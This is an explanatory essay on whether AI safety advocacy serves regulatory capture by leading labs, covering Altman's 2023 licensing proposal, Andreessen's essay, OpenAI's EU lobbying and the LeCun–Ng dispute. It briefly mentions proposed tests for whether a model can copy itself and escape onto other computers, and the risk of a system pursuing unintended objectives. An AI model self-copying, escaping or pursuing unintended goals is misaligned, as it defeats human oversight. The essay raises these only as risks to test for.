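# The charge that AI safety advocates serve regulatory capture, 2023 to 2026

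## What regulatory capture means and how the charge can be tested

AI safety advocates are people and groups, inside and outside AI companies, who want governments to act against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement of their concern, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who each ran a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did a number of professors who study pandemics,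 climate change or nuclear technology, but Meta's leaders did not.

Because both scientists and chief executives had signed, critics could say that the scientists were lending their moral authority to companies that stood to gain from regulation. Investors, scientists and government officials have made versions of this argument since 2023. This is the capture charge, the claim that warnings of catastrophic AI risk serve, by design or in effect, to win rules that protect leading AI companies from competition.

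The statement itself contained no proposal for a license, an agency or a limit of any kind. Anyone who makes the charge therefore has to connect the warning to an actual rule and show that the rule helps the labs at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how to do that.

### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry typically acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." The older view was that governments regulate to protect the public. Companies have reason to seek the state's help because it can coerce people and they can't. Stigler listed four things an industry might ask for: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute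 products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing.

Keeping new firms out usually helps an industry more than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses only a little from any one rule and has little reason to study it, while the firms have a great deal at stake.

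Stigler also offered statistical evidence, but it was weak. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where the average rail haul was longer and trucks threatened the railroads less. This pattern could reflect the railroads' influence, but it could also reflect concern for public safety. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, a later assessment of the article, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that long hauls may be a sign of a thinly populated state, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Stigler also assumed, without showing it, that what is good for an industry is bad for the public,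 but a rule can be good for both.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account leaves out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, included them in his. He had expected companies to welcome an ally against costly rules, but found that some feared he would get rid of the rules.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains its argument using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them too, because the laws shut down their legal competition for one day a week. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle's restatement sixteen years later, argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists make the public case, while the bootleggers put money into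 the politics and care about details that the Baptists may hardly notice. For example, a bootlegger will back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking.

Yandle's Baptists mean what they preach, and they may be right that Sunday drinking does real harm, whether or not a bootlegger profits from the law against it. The same reasoning applies to AI, where the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms in 2023 to attack the case for regulation. Showing that a bootlegger supports a rule gives a reason to read its fine print, but doesn't show whether the danger exists.

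Yandle later applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), writing that Altman's call for regulation "may well be altruistic" but also describing him as a potential bootlegger. One person can hold both roles, and outsiders have no good way to tell which one that person is acting in.

Unlike a bootlegger, who ignores the liquor law, a frontier lab would have to obey an AI law, so it would gain only if the law hurt its rivals more. Yandle's case of the northern spotted owl is a closer match. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the bird restricted logging on 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Similar restrictions kept other loggers out of more than five million acres of federal forest, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser, which had hired biologists to look for owl habitat on land other than its own, earned $86.6 million in the first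 quarter of 1992, up 81% from a year earlier.

### How a fixed cost falls on large and small firms

Capture by strict rules works the same way. Established firms obtain demanding rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests and file reports, which costs $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. Now suppose legislators exempt firms with revenue below $500 million.

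| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| $500 million | 1% of revenue | 1% of revenue |
| $10 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |

Without the exemption, the law would put the smallest firm out of business and barely affect the largest. Real rules have also burdened small firms more than large ones, even where they did some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), summarizing the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two examples. Big companies bear the costs of drug approval far more easily than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

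With the exemption, the smallest firms pay nothing, and the heaviest burden as a share of revenue falls instead on firms just above the threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $500 million in revenue takes on a $5 million bill for $1 million of extra revenue, so it might well prefer to stay below the threshold for a while. The giant still has an advantage over its mid-sized challengers, because the bill is 0.1% of its revenue and 1% of theirs, but the law no longer protects it from start-ups. Whether such a law shields the leading labs therefore depends on who their serious competitors are.

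Exemptions like this are fairly common in politics. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, and Stigler noticed that they often gained more from regulation than their market share would suggest. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%.

A percentage of revenue does not measure every barrier, though. Licensing, which requires firms to get government permission before developing or releasing certain models, can keep a firm out altogether even if the application fee is low. A revenue threshold also covers different companies from a compute threshold, which applies a rule above a set amount of training computation. A young company with rich investors and hardly any sales could exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold.

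### Weak rules can be capture too

Industry can seek less regulation as well as more. In capture by weak rules, firms obtain lax rules, exemptions or no rules at all, and so escape real oversight. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call this "corrosive" capture. As an example of the methods that can produce it, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes how two federal banking agencies, in the 1990s and early 2000s, stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks and federal thrifts. The agencies used preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption also comes up repeatedly in the AI disputes.

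In the same book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now much more common than pressure to expand it. AI commentators, however, usually use "regulatory capture" to mean big companies asking for strict rules to block newcomers, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. That usage biases the argument, because under it a company that lobbies against every rule can never be guilty of capture.

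### What counts as proof

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad policy that companies did not influence and good laws that companies lobbied for. On this view, some industry involvement is desirable, because AI companies know things about the technology that regulators need to learn.

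Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test by adding intent. To establish capture, they argue, someone must do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in terms definite enough that others could show the account to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted deliberately to bring the move about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

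Hardly any accusation gets that far. Accusers often stop once they have found who benefits, but the history of radio shows that benefit alone doesn't prove capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, which left little room for new stations to compete with existing ones. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture. Yet research that Moss and Carpenter summarize found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

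Incriminating documents can also mislead. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission "can be made, of great use to the railroads." Writers have quoted the letter for generations as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer expected. They consider the airline board probably the closest to a fully demonstrated case, but even there the evidence linking the airlines' actions to the board's decisions falls short.

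The account of the public interest is the hardest of the three requirements to meet for AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the laws that a legislature has passed. That helps little when the dispute is over whether to pass a law, because people then have only their own estimates of the danger. A rule that puts some start-ups out of business will be acceptable to someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, but a pure loss to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Part of the disagreement about capture is therefore a disagreement about AI risk, which evidence about lobbying cannot settle.

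Capture also comes in degrees. Companies may shape a rule in their favor and still leave the public better off than no rule would. Carpenter and Moss think this milder form is fairly widespread. They think the sensible response to it is usually to repair the rule, whereas people who allege capture tend to ask for repeal.

People who allege regulatory capture have interests too. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Susan Webb Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and asked the interest groups involved whether industry had captured the process. Groups that had taken part in the same rulemaking disagreed, even when they used the same definition, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes. The accusation alone is therefore poor evidence of capture, though it may still be correct, since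 a group that really had lost to a captured agency would also say yes. Wei and colleagues apply the point to AI. They question the sincerity of companies and investors whose complaints of capture suit their own business, and warn that such accusations can be premature while the rules are still under debate.

### Five claims inside the charge

People who make the capture charge against AI safety advocates are usually making several claims at once:

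1. The warnings are insincere.
2. The advocates depend on money from the labs.
3. The labs lobbied for the rules.
4. The rules would favor the labs.
5. Governments adopted the rules.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false. The claim of insincerity gets the most attention but may matter least, because on Yandle's theory a sincere Baptist can serve the bootlegger's interests, and a cynic can still be right about a danger. Evidence of insincerity would be a gap between what people say in public and what they say or do in private.

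Money is easier to trace, but a grant from a lab must be distinguished from a grant from a philanthropist who owns shares in one, and both from a salary. Funding can also influence people without anybody taking orders. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators come to see the world as an industry does, and lab-friendly researchers could conceivably have that effect on a government office. Carpenter and Moss would require, as for any other form of capture, that the firms set out to shape opinion for their own gain and that the public lost by it.

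The claim about lobbying has to be about a specific bill or rule. A chief executive can praise regulation in general at a hearing while the company's lobbyists try to weaken the only bill under consideration, and in that case the company's position on the bill is what counts. Whether a rule would favor the labs depends on details like those in the compliance example, such as where the threshold sits, who is exempt, and whether companies must file a report or get permission. Yandle's warning signs were clauses that spare existing producers and standards that are stricter for newcomers.

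The simplest claim to check is that a proposal was adopted. Capture is an outcome, so a proposal that fails in a legislature has not led to capture, even if its backers hoped it would. A failed attempt may still be evidence of what a company wanted.

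## Altman's licensing proposal and Andreessen's essay, 2023

In testimony to the US Senate, Sam Altman asked for an agency that could stop AI companies, including his own, from releasing their models. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later. A week after that, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that the people who want such rules are either naive or self-interested. People who make the capture charge now usually cite Altman's request as evidence and rely on Andreessen's essay for the theory behind it.

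### What Altman asked for

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who often criticizes the AI industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. Altman's answer, as it appears in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), had three parts:

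1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.
2. The government would set safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model meets the standards.

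When Senator Lindsey Graham said that losing a license could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that the proposed agency should have that power. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant the license for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work), and that nobody needed a licensing agency for what the models of 2023 could do.

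Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he preferred to define the line by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the line would get lighter rules. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made the exemption more explicit, saying that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. In his written answers to the senators that June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) again supported licensing for future top models, but said it was unsettled how to define those models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

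Regulatory capture had already come up at the Senate hearing, before Andreessen published his essay. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," and warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Marcus, who also wanted an agency, then used the term "regulatory capture," describing a sham in which "we just keep out the little players" by imposing so much burden. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead.

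Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, made the accusation that same week in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, which called the proposal "Sam Altman's regulatory moat." Altman responded to such criticism by saying that "regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold," according to a syndicated article in Mammoth Times.

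### Whether a license would have protected OpenAI

The exemption for small developers only partly answers the objection. A start-up that builds a product on OpenAI's models is OpenAI's customer, while a rival that trained a model just as good would have passed the threshold and needed a license. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models. He saw danger in that but also an advantage, because of "the fewer of us that you really have to keep a careful eye on." A regulator might well agree, but an incumbent would also want regulators to think so.

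Econlib's economic case against the proposal is that OpenAI can protect its profits either by spending heavily to improve its products or by getting the government to limit how many firms enter the market, and that the second is cheaper. A license requirement would also have been hard on developers of open-weight models above the threshold for needing one. Altman's written answers suggested that license holders might have to adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards, and a developer can't recall a model's parameters after publishing them. If the law fixed the threshold at a given level of capability, smaller developers would reach it as training became cheaper.

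The license might not have protected incumbents from competition, though. The leading company, which in 2023 was OpenAI, would have been the first to need approval for each new generation of models, and a slow agency would have given its competitors time to catch up. Altman also proposed none of the clauses that Yandle treats as warning signs, although a legislature could have added them later. One critic quoted in Mammoth Times argued that even if Altman's motives were pure, big companies like IBM would exploit a licensing system because they could afford to comply. At the hearing, however, IBM's witness opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

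The hearing produced only weak evidence about whether Altman was sincere. Marcus, who was sitting next to him, told the senators that Altman's fear was plain to see in person. Altman said that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Neither point is much evidence of what the company stood to gain. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that OpenAI immediately gained goodwill. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, told reporters afterward that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs."

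Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included a licensing body in a legislative framework in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. Altman's proposal was therefore at most an attempt at regulatory capture through strict rules.

### Andreessen's two groups

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, which published his *Why AI Will Save the World* on June 6, 2023. The essay describes fear of AI as a moral panic that various people are using to demand new laws. Following Yandle, it divides those people into Baptists, who sincerely believe that AI threatens disaster, and Bootleggers, chief executives who will make more money if regulation shields them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

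So far this is a fair use of Yandle's theory, with national Prohibition in place of Sunday closing laws. Andreessen then widens the Bootlegger group to include some apparent Baptists, saying that universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. He writes that anyone who takes a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger."

That is a different idea from Yandle's, because a researcher at a think tank has no competitors that an AI law could close down. Researchers may well have an interest in alarm, since worried donors give more, but they would have that interest whether the resulting law protected OpenAI or broke it up. The salary test also can't show whether people believe in the danger because of their job or took the job because they already believed in it. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google a month earlier to speak freely about the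 risks of AI, which is hard to explain as a way of earning money from them. Andreessen also assumes that the danger is imaginary when he writes "foster AI panic", but people are paid to warn about real dangers too, as epidemiologists are about pandemics.

The same test, applied evenly, also counts against Andreessen. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and his essay ends with a promise that he and the firm will back as many AI engineers as they can. He also sat on the board of Meta, which was developing its own AI models. His holdings are likely to be worth more if those companies face fewer rules, so he has the same kind of stake in weak rules that Altman's company had in a license. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the theory in July, when a partner at his firm interviewed him on a podcast the firm sponsored. The firm later opposed California's SB 1047 and spent money on elections.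 Neither Andreessen's investments nor a safety researcher's salary makes their views on AI wrong.

### Whether the Bootleggers always win

Andreessen argues that the Bootleggers usually get what they want from such reform movements, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail," but Andreessen says the big banks took over the effort and are now "much, much larger" as a result.

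Andreessen's only evidence is the growth of the big banks, and some of that growth came before Dodd-Frank. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia. The strongest part of Andreessen's case is that Dodd-Frank burdened small banks, as Peltzman says. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the law can explain only some of the decline. Andreessen also offers no evidence that the big banks shaped the law or that it harmed the public.

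Dodd-Frank's later history fits capture by weak rules at least as well. The act applied stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks lobbied against that threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many venture-backed start-ups, was one of the banks that had asked for relief. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and collapsed three months before Andreessen's essay appeared.

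Neither Prohibition nor Altman's licensing proposal is a good example of permanent victory. The United States repealed Prohibition after thirteen years and the bootleggers lost their business, while Altman's proposal never became law.

### Motives and merits

Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives," and then turns to the advocates' arguments. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people "a profound category error." He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asks what hypothesis the advocates are testing, what would prove them wrong, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

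A few paragraphs later, Andreessen returns to the motives of people who warn about AI. He suggests that developers who do so are claiming credit for the importance of their work, that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers," and that concern about AI risk has become a cult.

Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, objects that Andreessen psychoanalyzes people instead of answering them. It says his only argument on the actual issue is that AI is not alive, which it describes as an impressive number of questionable assumptions packed into one short sentence. This is a bit unfair, because his demand for a testable hypothesis is also an argument. But Point Nine is right that the argument about AI not being alive is weak. A chess program isn't alive and doesn't want anything in the human sense, yet it will beat nearly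 everyone who plays against it. The worry about advanced AI is that a capable system might pursue an objective its makers didn't intend, and that doesn't depend on whether the system is alive.

Andreessen thought the advocates had not given a good answer to his question about the danger zone. The question deserves one, and Altman's Senate testimony had already provided part of it. Altman had asked for tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as self-copying, so that somebody would know when a model had acquired them. One can think that those tests are inadequate, or that a license is the wrong response to failing them, but they are an attempt to define what would count as evidence of danger.

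Andreessen himself says that Bootleggers can use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right." That would be a reason to repair the rule rather than drop it, but he doesn't consider repairing it.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe seems at odds with the charge that it wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. The EU's draft AI Act put heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, and OpenAI tried to keep them from applying to its own models. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published by TIME on June 20, 2023, reported this lobbying based on documents that the magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

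Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk. That September, the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, and for permission to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

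The version that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. It omitted the amendment, exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, and set a separate, shorter list of duties for general-purpose models. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. OpenAI responded that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

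It is much less clear that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, and both had far more influence in Brussels. The Parliament's text was also only a position for the final negotiations. The law the EU adopted in 2024 puts extra obligations on the most powerful general-purpose models, identified partly by a compute threshold, much as Altman had suggested to Ossoff. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American developer to sign the code of practice for such models, though it wants Europe to keep simplifying its rules.

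OpenAI can reply that it never contradicted itself. It asked Brussels for light rules on its existing models and Washington for strict rules on much more powerful models that nobody had built yet. Those positions are consistent, but they also suited OpenAI, because under both policies the products that were earning it money would have escaped the strictest rules. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained to TIME that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but said no when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. In May 2023, the same month as the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, but he soon took that back.

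The lobbying fits capture by weak rules, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that Altman's license was an attempt at capture by strict ones. Documents show what the company wanted, and the draft moved in that direction. Harm to the public is harder to establish, since few people will suffer because a chatbot that can help draft a job description gets no special oversight. It matters more who has to meet the duties that general-purpose developers avoid. Microsoft and Google wanted those duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks, and TIME pointed out that these companies are often smaller. A light rule for model developers can therefore also favor big companies over small ones, a possibility that Andreessen's essay leaves out.

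### What Andreessen and Altman said later

In December 2024 Andreessen made a more specific accusation on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. He said that in meetings that spring, Biden administration officials had described plans to let two or three large companies develop AI under close government control, and had told him not to bother funding AI start-ups.

If officials said this, it is stronger evidence than anything in the essay, because it means the government itself was planning something like a cartel. But the claim rests on Andreessen's recollection of private conversations, and he had endorsed Donald Trump that summer. The administration's public policy was different. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but did not make them get a license. In July 2024 the Commerce Department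 advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. In his account, Andreessen also doesn't say that the big companies had asked for the plan. Officials might prefer a handful of companies simply because they are easier to supervise, the advantage Altman had mentioned to Booker. Such a policy could be very bad, but without industry influence it wouldn't be regulatory capture.

By 2025, Altman had stopped calling for licensing. On May 8, he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft, AMD and the cloud computing company CoreWeave. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier. He urged Congress to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake." He said it would be disastrous to require developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models, which he had proposed in 2023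 for the most capable ones.

Critics can fairly take Altman's reversal on licensing as a sign that he hadn't meant his 2023 proposal, but it fits poorly with the theory that he wanted to keep competitors out. OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023, including Chinese developers of open-weight models, so a barrier to entry in the American market should have been more valuable to it. Perhaps Altman had concluded that Congress would never pass a licensing law, or that a license would slow OpenAI down more than its rivals. A simpler explanation is that he adapted to the Senate, where concern had shifted from safety in 2023 to China in 2025, by arguing for speed instead of a new agency.

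OpenAI's later positions are closer to the second testimony than to the first. The company has argued that most developers and open-source models should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and should not have to follow fifty different sets of state rules. In a later statement, it said a federal framework should avoid "entrenching incumbents." In June 2026 it published a proposal for such a framework, which includes outside evaluation of the most advanced models. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the evaluator would have no power to block a release. That power was central to Altman's 2023 request to the Senate, and without it the proposal is more open to the charge that its rules are too weak than that they are too strict.

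## LeCun, Ng and the dispute over open models, October 2023

By the autumn of 2023, the capture charge had spread from investors to some of the scientists who helped build modern AI. In the last days of October, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng accused AI companies of trying to use regulation against open competitors. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Ng, a Stanford professor who had once taught Sam Altman, had co-founded the research group Google Brain. The British government was about to host its AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2, and Google DeepMind was closely involved in shaping the government's approach, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*.

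Other critics had made a similar point in May. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that the industry leaders who signed it were proposing rules that would "further cement their power." LeCun and Ng argued more specifically that such rules would hurt the developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Most people in the dispute called such models "open source."

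### LeCun's accusation

The exchange began on October 29, when Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wrote that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Altman and others couldn't be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone," as DailyAI reports. LeCun replied that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were trying to capture AI regulation.

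In the full post, which the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces, LeCun told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to lobbyists who wanted to ban open AI research and development. If the lobbyists succeeded, LeCun predicted, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the systems from which people get their information, which would be bad for democracy and cultural diversity. Two days later he told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies protect their business.

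LeCun accepted rules for products and thought them necessary where lives depend on the software, as in driving assistance. He objected to rules on research and development, particularly limits on computation.

### Ng's accusation

In an interview that the Australian Financial Review published on October 30, Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction," and that lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) notes that he named nobody. Several outlets reported that Ng had accused Big Tech of "lying". The remarks they quoted don't contain that word, but creating fear to block a competitor is deliberate deception.

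Ng objected mainly to licensing, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder* also quotes him as saying that no regulation would be better than what many countries were heading toward, but that "thoughtful regulation would be much better than no regulation."

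In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to a US Senate forum soon afterward, Ng explained what he meant by thoughtful regulation. He argued that governments should regulate applications, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and not the underlying technology. He compared a large AI model to a powerful electric motor, which can go into a car or a weapon, and said it makes sense to regulate weapons but not motors. He also wanted obligations to grow with a product's reach, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would have more obligations than a research project with 100.

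That proposal would be hard to call capture through strict rules, because the heaviest duties would fall on the companies that already have the most customers. But reach is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a single user could cause a catastrophe with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Ng could accept that gap because he thought the danger was tiny. As an illustration, he multiplied three estimates for the next hundred years:

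1. The chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity is less than 0.1%.
2. The chance that other leading systems fail to expose or stop it is less than 1%.
3. The chance that it gains the means to kill everyone is less than 1%.

The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng admitted that his assumptions were debatable, and the second looks especially doubtful. Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Companies train their models in similar ways, so whatever made one system dangerous might well affect the others, which would then be much less likely to stop it. Raising all three numbers tenfold would raise the product a thousandfold, to 1 in 10,000.

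### Sincere warnings and deliberate deception

LeCun's accusation can be true even if every warning is sincere. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes him as saying that "lying" was a big word he hadn't used and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk." He thought they exaggerated it, and that a superiority complex led them to trust themselves, but not the public, with AI. He wasn't entirely consistent, since he had also joked that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning his own, was not lying about the risk.

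This is close to Yandle's original theory, with the scientists as Baptists and the companies as bootleggers, though some of the companies may believe the warnings too. One could check it without knowing anyone's private beliefs, by asking whether the companies lobbied for rules that would shut out open models and whether the scientists' warnings made such rules more likely.

Ng's accusation depends on private beliefs. Showing that executives were spreading a fear they didn't share would take something like internal emails or testimony from former employees, and Ng offered no such evidence. He was more careful in his newsletter that month. In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he accepted that many worried people were sincere, but said that others had a financial incentive to spread fear, because individuals could earn speaking fees, non-profits could raise money and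 legislators could attract campaign contributions. These incentives are real, but like Andreessen's salary test, they can't show whether someone is lying. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng wrote that the motives behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess" and that he preferred to argue about what policies would do.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said that Big Tech was using an ideology of existential risk to promote its products and shore up its position. She and others argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs. In this version of the charge, regulatory capture would take the form of weak rules rather than strict ones.

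### The replies

Hassabis told CNBC on October 31 that DeepMind was not trying to achieve regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and loss of control over much more capable systems. He said governments should start on the last of these early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening."

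That is a reason to regulate, but it doesn't answer LeCun's complaint about open models. If anything, Hassabis confirmed that open models were at issue, because he described misuse as a question about the proliferation of AI systems and who has access to them. Unlike Hassabis's company, Meta could not limit access to its own models without changing how it did business.

Hinton replied that Ng was calling the idea of extinction from AI a big-tech conspiracy, and that one data point didn't fit: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." This is good evidence that Hinton was sincere, and it shows that companies didn't just make up the worry. It doesn't rule out that companies exploit the worry, which was most of what Ng had alleged. It also doesn't answer LeCun, who had said that Hinton was helping the companies inadvertently.

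In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), Bengio said that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows" whether AI threatens humanity, and that dismissing the possibility without strong evidence was dangerous. But he accepted part of LeCun's concern, calling the concentration of power the "number two problem" after existential risk, and urged governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies. Both men feared that a few companies would control AI, but they disagreed about whether publishing powerful models was a safe way to prevent it.

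### What the heads of the largest companies said

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected public statements by the leaders of Big Tech firms for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He counted nine technology firms among the world's ten most valuable companies, and found that Elon Musk was the only current Big Tech leader who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. If Big Tech were spreading fear of extinction to win regulation, one would expect its leaders to talk about extinction.

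| Company | Leader | Public position that Lovely found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | "not at all worried" about human-level AI showing up |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | Called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped |
| Apple | Tim Cook | Called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction |
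| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Had never worried about the technology |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Named humanity losing control of AI as a possible downside |
| TSMC | C. C. Wei | No statement found |
| Tesla and xAI | Elon Musk | Had warned of existential risk for over a decade |

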